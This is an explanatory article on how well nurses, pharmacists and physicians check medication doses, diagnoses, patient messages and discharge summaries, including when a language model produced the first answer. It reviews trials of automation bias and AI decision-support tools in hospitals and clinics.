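Each second check in the Sydney study took an average of 6.4 minutes of the checking nurse's time. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day and required a double check for roughly 69% of them, which comes to 133 nursing hours a day, or about A$2.7 million a year. These figures leave out the time spent looking for a second nurse, during which the patient may be waiting for pain relief or an antibiotic. In the 2026 trial, independent double-checking added about five minutes per set of medications.

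One 24-bed children's intensive care unit in the United States switched from double checks to single checks. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, compared the periods before and after the change, covering 37,968 high-risk doses over 40 months. Reported medication errors, deaths and lengths of stay didn't change significantly. The average time per check fell from 9.7 minutes to 1.9, and the share of nurses in favour of single checks rose from 59% to 94%.

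These results are reassuring, but the main measure, reported errors, is weak. Staff can report only the errors they notice, so removing the second checker could let more errors through and also leave fewer people to notice them. Deaths and lengths of stay don't depend on staff noticing errors, but so many other things affect them that a modest rise in drug errors might not produce a visible change.

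### The 95% figure

ISMP is more positive, citing studies in which independent double checks detected up to 95% of errors. It calculates that checks this effective would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. The 95% figure comes from pharmacy research published in 1998 and 2001. In the later study, researchers planted errors in medication carts and sample orders, and neither workload nor time on shift affected how many the checkers found. Checking may work better in pharmacies. One safety officer in the English survey thought independent checking came naturally to pharmacy staff, who do it routinely in the dispensary.

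Detection rates elsewhere in ISMP's summary are lower and vary with the task. A second person caught 58% of drug errors in anaesthesia. In a simulation of wrong-patient errors, second nurses using a general checklist caught 15%, while those whose checklist included verifying the patient's identifiers caught 80%.

Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, also found large differences between types of error. They randomised 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks during a simulated case of adult sepsis. Every double-checking pair noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% in the single-check group. Only 33% of double-checking pairs noticed a wrong weight-based dose, compared with 9% in the single-check group. Both double-check results are better than the independence formula predicts (79% and 17%),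 so working together may sometimes help, but only seven double-check pairs and two single-check pairs caught the dose error. Discussion could also do harm, as when some second nurses wrongly reassured a colleague who had voiced a concern.

The wider literature can't settle the question. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 examined whether double checking reduced patient harm, and only three reported whether or how they had separated independent checks from primed ones.

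ISMP's case for selective use is stronger than its headline figure. If there are 10 errors in every 100 doses, as in ISMP's example, the detection rates from the 2026 trial imply that a single check leaves 3.4 errors and an independent double check leaves 2.2. The second nurse therefore prevents about one more error per 100 doses. At 6.4 minutes a check, preventing that error takes more than nine hours of nursing time. This rough estimate combines different settings, but it shows why the severity of the error matters so much. Nine hours is much easier to justify for preventing a fatal dose of chemotherapy than for a vitamin dose noticed late.

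ISMP therefore doesn't recommend an independent double check for every child. It prefers barcode scanning to confirm the right patient and drug, and a second nurse to catch problems such as a wrongly programmed infusion pump. It also warns against adding more and more checks to the same step. In its example, a prescriber, the record system, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all verify a cancer patient's body surface area, but nobody verifies that the chemotherapy is for the right day of the treatment cycle.

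### When the first answer comes from an AI

Review of AI output is usually a primed check, like most of the checks in Sydney. The independence formula therefore doesn't apply when a physician reads an AI's suggested heparin dose before deciding whether to accept it.

People can also loaf when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others double-checked boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot's marks were right until the last part of the experiment, when it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, and students working alone found 4.2. Both groups looked at nearly the whole surface of each board and rated their effort as high, so the students working after the robot probably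 searched as widely but less attentively.

Reaching their own answer first gives clinicians some, but not complete, protection against the AI's influence. Doraiswamy and Benioff recommend this for an AI tool that looks for swelling and small bleeds on brain scans, after a Duke University team found that it helped expert radiologists but also raised false alarms. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own independent one, and it influenced them more under time pressure.

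Assessing a case before seeing the AI's analysis didn't improve physicians' average scores in a randomised trial with 70 participants. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that physicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that wasn't significant. Without AI they scored 75%. But the AI scored well on its own, so following it usually helped, and it's hard to tell from average scores what happens in the occasional case where the AI is wrong and the check is needed.

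The same trial showed that physicians' answers can also influence the AI's. When the AI had the physician's answer before giving its own, its output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) later tested 21 configurations of language models on published cases. Misleading clinician input made the models less likely to list the correct diagnosis, by 5.4 percentage points on average, though several of the models that reasoned for longer showed no significant drop. An AI second opinion is therefore more informative if the software produces it without access to the clinician's opinion.

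An independent check is easy to arrange for a weight-based dose. The physician enters a dose, the software calculates one separately, and the screen shows both only after each is final. If they differ, a prompt can direct the physician to the measured weight and the latest laboratory result, which is more specific than an instruction to "review the output".

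## Physicians given wrong diagnoses by a language model

A physician can check a suggested dose with a little arithmetic, but can't look up the right diagnosis for a particular patient. To reject a wrong diagnosis, the physician has to work through the case again and trust the result over the model's fluent answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 to test how well physicians do this.

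All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case they could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, consult conventional references, or do both. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six.

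| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

### How the scoring worked

*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the trial's registration, sets out the scoring scheme. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses and earned a point for each plausible one. For each diagnosis, they could also earn up to two points for supporting findings and up to two for opposing findings. The top diagnosis and the next steps earned further points. Everett and colleagues used a scheme with the same parts and a total of 19 points, only two of them for the top diagnosis. If the Lahore scheme adds up the same way, a physician could choose the wrong disease and still score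 89%. The second row of the table is closer to what would determine a patient's treatment.

Both rows understate the effect of wrong advice because they average over six cases, three of which had sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those three, the whole unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in top diagnoses came from the other three, where the gap would be about 29 points. Physicians would then have chosen correctly in roughly 62% of the cases with wrong advice. The figure was probably lower among those who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

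### Why training and free choice didn't prevent the loss

The course covered critical evaluation, but a physician who knows that language models make mistakes still doesn't know which three of six recommendations are wrong. Finding out requires re-examining every case, so the tool then saves little work. Being able to ignore ChatGPT only helps a physician who already suspects a problem. Physicians who opened its answer were probably often unsure of their own, which made it hard for them to reject. Since everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped, and untrained physicians might have lost more accuracy.

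Experience only partly protects physicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

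The source of the advice may matter less than how competent it seems. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a radiologist.

The Lahore trial had no group of physicians working without AI, so it can't show whether using a ChatGPT that is wrong half the time is worse than not using it. Physicians tend to benefit when the advice is mostly right. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises reviews from 2026 which found that clinicians with a language model do better on average than clinicians alone, though the benefit varies widely with the model, the study design and the type of case.

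### A traffic light made from three models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up trial posted in June 2026, tested cues meant to tell physicians when to be suspicious of a model's advice. The 72 participants, again with AI training, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice offered to every participant contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the participants also saw two cues beside the advice: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and an accuracy rating for that particular recommendation, with a traffic-light colour. Those who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

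Under the registered plan, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages their ratings to set the signal. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange if it is between that figure and 100%, and green only if all three models are completely confident. GPT-5.1 also generates the recommendations, so only the other two models give an outside opinion.

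If the stated accuracy is 85%, the light turns red for ratings of 95, 90 and 40, which average 75. It turns orange for ratings of 100, 100 and 70, which average 90, so the physician can't tell that one model's rating was well below 85.

If all three models share an error, they can all give a wrong recommendation full marks. The light then turns green, and the physician is probably worse off than with no signal. How often this would happen depends on how much the models' misses overlap, as with the pairs of nurses checking children's doses. If each model misses 20% of wrong recommendations, all three miss 0.8% if their misses are unrelated and 20% if they always miss the same ones. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so their misses are probably related.

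The follow-up didn't test shared errors, and its design may have made them rarer than in practice. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it might never have made. It may well rate its own mistakes highly, because it already favored those answers when it produced them.

The two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT, so subtracting one result from the other doesn't show that the cues recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the first trial. Physicians in the follow-up also saw both cues together, so the overall score doesn't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the light.

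Warnings can also make people reject good advice. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists checked filled prescriptions with an AI that displayed its uncertainty, with one that didn't, or alone. Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty were the most likely to reject a correctly filled drug that the AI had advised them to accept. Those who saw the AI's advice without its uncertainty sometimes relied on it too much. Wrongly rejecting a diagnosis can delay treatment, which is more serious than the few minutes lost when a pharmacist wrongly rejects a bottle.

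### Whether the physician or the AI goes first

Physicians could instead commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues, including Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, compared the two orders in their trial and found no significant difference in overall scores. The confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of the physician going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first, and they had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

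Committing first was therefore a disadvantage in these cases, where the AI alone scored 87% and the researchers planted no errors. People also become attached to their first answer. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians who had listed possible diagnoses before seeing the AI's suggestions tended to stick to their list.

Having physicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's leaves a record of what the AI changed. Everett and colleagues could therefore compare each physician's answers before and after the AI's input. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four. When physicians see the AI's answer first, nobody can make this comparison or tell a physician whom the AI misled from one who was wrong from the start.

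In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians occasionally replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, even though they had answered first. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also moved towards the AI's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

Neither trial shows whether committing to a diagnosis before seeing the model's would have helped the physicians in Lahore. Qazi's team planted errors but didn't vary the order of work, while Everett's team compared different orders without planting errors. A trial that did both would be more useful to hospitals than either.

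### An AI that checks the clinician in Nairobi

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, a language model checks the clinician's work instead of the reverse. Penda's clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, write their own notes, diagnoses and prescriptions. A tool called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, reads each entry when the clinician moves on to the next field. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but unlike a hard stop, it lets the clinician continue without changing the decision.

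*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Physicians who didn't know which visits had involved AI rated a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Their median visit took 16.4 minutes, against 13.0 without the tool. Among patients reached by phone eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

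OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters. The raters judged written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care.

At first, clinicians using AI Consult finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the software more reliable, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with peers, and the share fell to 20%. An infant with low oxygen died during the early weeks, after AI Consult had issued several red alerts. The clinician may never have seen them, because the software didn't yet display alerts reliably.

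Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial designed to measure the benefit to patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Expert reviewers again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. One of the researchers told NPR, for *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

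The reviewers in that trial also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%. Good advice that clinicians didn't act on was a more common problem here than bad advice that they followed, which is the problem the Lahore team set out to study.

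Clinicians in the same clinic can ignore good AI advice and follow harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the tool. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, although the advice nearly always matched local guidelines. The AI gave actively harmful advice in 115 encounters, and in 67 of these the advice ended up in the final record. However, clinicians who used the tool completely removed a risk from their original notes in 118 encounters.

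Penda's staff had found no unsafe advice when they audited about 100 cases from the early version. If the true rate was the 7.8% that the physicians later found, the chance of seeing none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups probably had different standards for harm, so a hospital should be wary of a vendor's claim that a small internal audit found no problems.

### From written cases to hospital wards

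Written cases with planted errors are a good way to test whether wrong advice causes physicians to make mistakes. The physicians all see the same patient, the researchers know the right answer, and random assignment means that a difference between groups comes from the advice. A small trial can also measure the effect of wrong advice because researchers can plant many errors. A study of real visits would need thousands of patients to collect as many wrong recommendations, and reviewers would still disagree about which ones were wrong.

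The average loss in such a trial doesn't predict the loss on a ward, though, because it depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and physicians' accuracy in those cases falls by the 29 percentage points that the Lahore figures imply. Physicians would then make about 1.5 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients because of the errors, compared with 14 fewer when half the advice is wrong. The hospital would have to weigh that loss against any improvement from the AI in the other 95 cases.

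The loss per wrong answer may also differ in practice. On a ward, a physician might see dozens of good recommendations before a bad one, and Dratsch's radiologists began trusting theirs after only 10. Clinicians also have less time than the Lahore physicians, who had 12.5 minutes per case with the history and test results already written out. One of Penda's clinical officers told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, and that time must also cover the examination and notes.

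However, a physician on a ward has chances to catch an AI's error that written cases do not offer. The physician can go back to the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and may notice that the patient looks much sicker than the AI's diagnosis implies. Simulated consultations with actors are closer to practice, but most randomised studies of diagnostic AI still use static text, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

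### What hospitals can build into the software

For a diagnosis where a mistake could do serious harm, the software should hide the AI's answer until the physician has saved their own. Physicians don't reliably keep to this order on their own. Everett and colleagues told 43 physicians to answer first, and six departed from the procedure in at least one case, even in a supervised session with a facilitator present. The prompt also told the model to compare its answer with the physician's, but it failed to do so in 10% of cases. For ordinary visits, Penda's design produces the same order without an extra step, because the clinician has to write a diagnosis anyway.

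The screen should also show evidence from source documents beside the suggestion, such as laboratory results for and against the diagnosis. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute because it can be fluent even when the diagnosis is wrong. Research cited in the pharmacist study found that explanations may even increase overreliance. According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, it is unclear how different explanation formats affect physicians' decisions. Hospitals therefore have less evidence for this choice than for warning signals, and should test a layout on their own staff before relying on it.

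To flag doubtful cases, a hospital could have each recommendation rated by models from several developers other than the one whose model wrote it. It could display the lowest rating instead of the average, so that higher ratings don't hide it, though this would produce more false alarms. Penda found in testing that clinicians start to ignore alerts when the threshold is too low.

A green light needs particular care because it can appear when the clinician's decision is wrong. In Korom's study, raters found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where AI Consult's last mark for the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 34% of visits where its last mark for treatment was green. Penda had added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. A neutral mark reading "check finished" would also end the wait, without suggesting that the decision is right.

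## Messages and discharge summaries drafted by AI

At Penda, software checks the records that clinicians write. When a language model drafts a discharge summary or a reply to a patient, the clinician has to check the draft. In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the US Naval Research Laboratory tested how well physicians do this. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to portal messages, which patients send through a secure website linked to their records. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts.

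At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The average physician missed two-thirds of them, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors, which would have taken quite different checks to find:

| Error in the draft | What a reviewer would need to consult |
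| --- | --- |
| A misspelt drug name | The medication list in the chart |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Current vaccination guidance |
| No urgency about signs of a possible blood clot | The patient's message, read for warning signs |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis mistaken for a stomach bug | The message, then an urgent test of blood sugar and ketones |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that occurs when the body lacks insulin. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, so it's easy to mistake for a virus, and only five physicians caught it. The chart might not have helped, because ketoacidosis is often the first sign that a child has diabetes. Comparing the draft with the chart would reliably expose only one of the four errors, the misspelt drug name. To find the two missed emergencies, a physician had to read and think about the patient's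 message before accepting the draft's answer.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so for each faulty draft, at least one physician in five made edits but left the error in. A hospital therefore can't treat an edit as proof that a physician checked the draft. Afterwards, 75% of the physicians said the drafts were safe to use and 90% said they trusted them, which fits the automation bias seen in the diagnosis trials. But all 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies.

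### How much editing a reply needs

Reviewing drafts also takes time. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the editing burden using 146,000 conversations from the portal of a rural health system served by Dartmouth researchers. They used about 144,000 of these to train models and tested drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. Another model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete, so the estimates do not come from clinicians editing the drafts themselves.

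Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best among the commercial models when its prompt described what good replies contain. About 20% of its draft content matched the clinician's reply, and the matches covered 43% of what the clinician wrote. A clinician who wanted that exact reply would have to delete about four-fifths of the draft and write more than half of the reply. The researchers combined the two percentages into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as 26% less editing.

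That score is a weak measure of safety, because clinicians' own replies also differ. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the estimated editing fell by only 24%. Much of the predicted editing therefore reflects style and judgement, and a draft could need heavy editing without containing any errors.

The drafts' omissions are more worrying. Models without special prompts or training asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. They offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 34% of replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she constantly felt sick. The AI suggested that the drug might require a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. In the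 planted errors about the blood clot and the child, a reassuring answer also replaced an urgent question.

Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study, told Dartmouth that someone who has to change 75% of a draft may do better to start from scratch. He guessed that the benefit would become substantial only if physicians had to edit less than 30%. In live use, clinicians often discard the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of them. The software also drafted replies to messages that staff never answered, which gave them more to read. When clinicians used a draft, they saved about 20 seconds, or 7% of the response time, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

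### Information that isn't in the chart

When clinicians review visit notes that AI has drafted from recordings, they mostly edit medical content. In 200 encounters analysed in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, they edited orders in 40.0%, symptoms in 30.3% and prescriptions in 27.3%, but language style in only 7.2%.

Many of the edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes draw on facts the software never had. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 encounters from a commercial note-writing product and estimated that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one addition that the model's inputs didn't support. A clinician may have seen a new laboratory result, examined the patient without describing the findings aloud, or spoken to a colleague. A reviewer who had only the recording and the chart couldn't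 know that these facts were missing, so the person who saw the patient should review the note while they still remember the visit.

The physician who signs a discharge summary may have taken over the patient's care only the day before, and may not know details from the first week of the stay that are recorded in the notes the software processed. April Liang, a hospital physician at Stanford, found AI summaries most useful for patients recently handed over. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a draft that alerted her to a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the stay but which the patient's regular doctor needed to know about.

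### Errors in AI-drafted discharge summaries

The most detailed comparison comes from the University of California, San Francisco. For *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), reviewers read the notes from 100 hospital stays and looked for errors in two summaries of each, without knowing which one GPT-4 Turbo had written:

| Average errors per summary | AI | Physician |
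| --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Invented facts | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The physicians' summaries contained as many "invented" facts as the AI's, perhaps because physicians included things they knew but had never written in the notes. On a harm scale from 0 to 7, the AI summaries averaged 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36, both below the level for mild, passing distress. But reviewers thought six of the AI's errors could cause permanent harm or worse, five of them omissions. The physicians' summaries had five errors this serious, all omissions.

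Stanford tested a newer system, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a working ward. For ten weeks in 2025, 11 physicians received a new draft for each patient every morning. They used the drafts in 57% of 384 discharges and gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented facts in two. They thought 88 of the 100 could have gone out unedited with no potential for harm. They thought 11 could have caused mild harm, though in most cases the likelihood was low, and one was likely to cause moderate harm.

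In that last case, the draft correctly stated that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection from an unrelated condition. The next doctor could have misunderstood why the patient was taking it, although independent reviewers later judged that this summary posed no risk. Stanford's physicians reported fewer omissions than the reviewers in San Francisco found. The newer model probably explains some of the difference, but busy physicians are also less likely to notice omissions than reviewers asked to search the notes for them.

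AI drafts can also match physicians' summaries on average and still include a few bad ones. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs at a Dutch hospital, with the AI versions drafted by a tool built into Epic's record system, and found no difference in total scores. But both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI's. They both rejected nine of the AI's summaries, or about one in 32. The AI drafts were unedited, and the hospital now requires clinicians to review and edit them in routine use.

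### What review changes

Whether editing improves a summary seems to depend on the quality of the draft. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 17 eye doctors in Kyoto. Unedited drafts from a small, fast model were the worst documents. Drafts that doctors had edited scored better in most respects than documents they wrote alone. Editing saved an average of 59 seconds on each discharge summary but added 53 seconds to each referral letter, and chance could explain both differences.

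*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on a Seoul hospital's own discharge notes. Reviewers rated its unedited drafts slightly more complete and correct than the versions physicians had edited, though the edited versions were more concise. The physicians may have cut useful details along with unnecessary ones. Their median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.0, but they had written up the same 50 cases by hand earlier, so familiarity probably explains part of the reduction.

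The Seoul drafts contained one invented event, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, but the least experienced left it in, which could have misled the next doctor about how the injury had been treated.

A short deadline makes such misses more likely. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) gave trainee physicians at New York University ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to edit a summary. The trainees changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text, but senior physicians who compared the edited versions found more invented or wrong details in the AI's. They judged the physician's version more accurate in 26% of comparisons and the AI's in 9.5%. Most of the differences were slight, and the models were from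 2023. Still, missed errors seem to be part of the reason the trainees changed less of the AI's text.

Stanford's physicians believed that each draft saved them more than ten minutes, but time logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. The researchers suggest that correcting a draft feels easier than writing one, and the physicians did report less burnout. But if a hospital plans staffing around a ten-minute saving, its physicians won't have time to check the drafts carefully.

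### Links from each sentence to the chart

Showing reviewers where each statement came from can speed up the check. A patient's record can contain hundreds or thousands of notes, as *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* points out, and finding the right one can mean going through many screens. With *LCDS* (2025), a system that drafts discharge summaries, a reviewer can click a sentence to highlight the matching sentences in the record. After the New York trial, Small and colleagues worked with Epic to add similar citations to its drafts.

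Links from sentences in the draft to notes in the record make it easier to catch an invented fact, because the reviewer finds nothing to support it. They're less useful for catching omissions, because missing information has no sentence to link from. A link may also lead to an outdated note that supports the sentence, so the reviewer sees a match and moves on.

There is little evidence that such aids improve review. Small and colleagues added the citations after their trial, so the trial didn't test whether citations help. *CARE* (2026) tested a related feature that flags possible omissions and invented facts. Three clinicians, all co-authors, reviewed 75 summaries, some with flags and some without. Their editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags. One clinician rewrote most of the summaries from scratch and so used the flags less. The test was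 too small to rule out a benefit, but a hospital shouldn't assume that links or flags let its physicians review faster without missing more.

Software can also do a first check. *VeriFact* (2025) compares the facts in a drafted summary with the patient's other notes. Like a human reviewer who relies on the chart, it can't check the summary against bedside conversations that staff didn't write down.

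### Checking a summary that restarts a stopped drug

Suppose a 78-year-old woman takes apixaban, an anticoagulant, to prevent strokes caused by an irregular heartbeat. She comes into hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer, and her physicians stop the apixaban that day. A specialist treats the ulcer and advises keeping her off the drug until a clinic visit in two weeks. When she is due to go home, the AI drafts a discharge summary telling her regular doctor to continue apixaban.

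This error could easily arise because her admission note lists apixaban among her home medications, and *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) notes that discharge summaries may include a list of admission medications. A model can also invent the instruction. Reviewers for *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found a made-up plan to continue medications as prescribed, and interim plans that the AI had presented as final.

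The reviewing physician should start with the chart and list which drugs the team stopped, started or changed. The list gives the physician an answer of their own to compare with the draft, and makes omissions easier to see. Then the physician goes through the draft line by line:

| Line in the draft | Source document | What the physician finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue apixaban 5 mg twice daily | Discharge orders and the record of doses given | The team stopped it on the first day and never restarted it |
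| Omeprazole for reflux | Specialist's note | The drug is to heal the ulcer, and she needs it for eight weeks |
| Haemoglobin stable at 10.2 | Laboratory results | That was the second day's result, and the latest is 8.9 |
| See regular doctor as needed | Specialist's note and appointments | She needs a blood test in one week and a clinic visit in two |
| No line on biopsy | List of pending results | The laboratory hasn't yet reported on a sample from her stomach |

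If the apixaban line has a link, it probably leads to the admission note, which lists the drug. The physician has to find the most recent source, not just one that matches, and check the reason given for each drug just as carefully. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI attributed a higher dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, to worsening diabetes. The full record showed that the clinician had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one.

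Deleting the apixaban line would still leave the woman at risk of a stroke if nobody restarts the drug, so the physician has to state in the summary why the team stopped it, who will decide about restarting it, and when. If the notes conflict about the plan, the physician should call the specialist. The physician also needs to correct the prescriptions and the patient's instructions if they contain the same mistake.

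A hospital could prevent much of this by having software copy the medication list from the signed discharge orders instead of letting the language model write it, much as the Seoul system takes the main diagnosis from a separate field in the record. A hard stop could block the physician's signature if the narrative included an instruction to continue a drug that wasn't in the orders. The physician would still have to check that the orders were right, and the software couldn't detect a missing explanation.

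### Deciding that a patient may leave

The fall in haemoglobin from 10.2 to 8.9 may mean that the woman is still bleeding, in which case she shouldn't go home. Checking this is more urgent than wording the summary, since a physician could correct every line of the draft and still discharge her too early.

Hospitals use discharge-readiness tools to estimate which patients are likely to leave in the next day or so, which helps staff plan beds, transport and prescriptions. They use readmission scores to estimate the chance that a patient will return, usually within 30 days, and to choose who gets a follow-up call, a pharmacist's review or an early appointment. US hospitals also have a financial reason to use these scores, because Medicare reduces payments to hospitals with too many readmissions for certain conditions.

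Neither a discharge-readiness prediction nor a readmission score establishes that a patient is well enough to leave. A readiness tool trained on past discharges predicts when physicians would usually send a similar patient home, and they may have sent some of those past patients home too soon because the hospital needed beds. A readmission score can be high for a stable patient with a long history of heart failure, who may gain nothing from another night in hospital, and low for someone with a new bleed if it doesn't include the latest blood test. To check either prediction, a physician has to examine the patient, read the recent results and find out whether anyone can help at home.

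A physician, or another practitioner authorised by state law and the hospital, must make the discharge decision and sign the order. CMS lets physicians delegate writing the discharge summary to staff such as nurse practitioners, but expects the physician responsible for the stay to sign it too. The order and the summary are separate documents, so a hospital can let AI draft the summary while forbidding it to issue the order. The ban on unreviewed clinical decisions in KHI's template doesn't explicitly include discharge, so a hospital that adopts the template should add it.

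## When hospital computers enforced prohibitions

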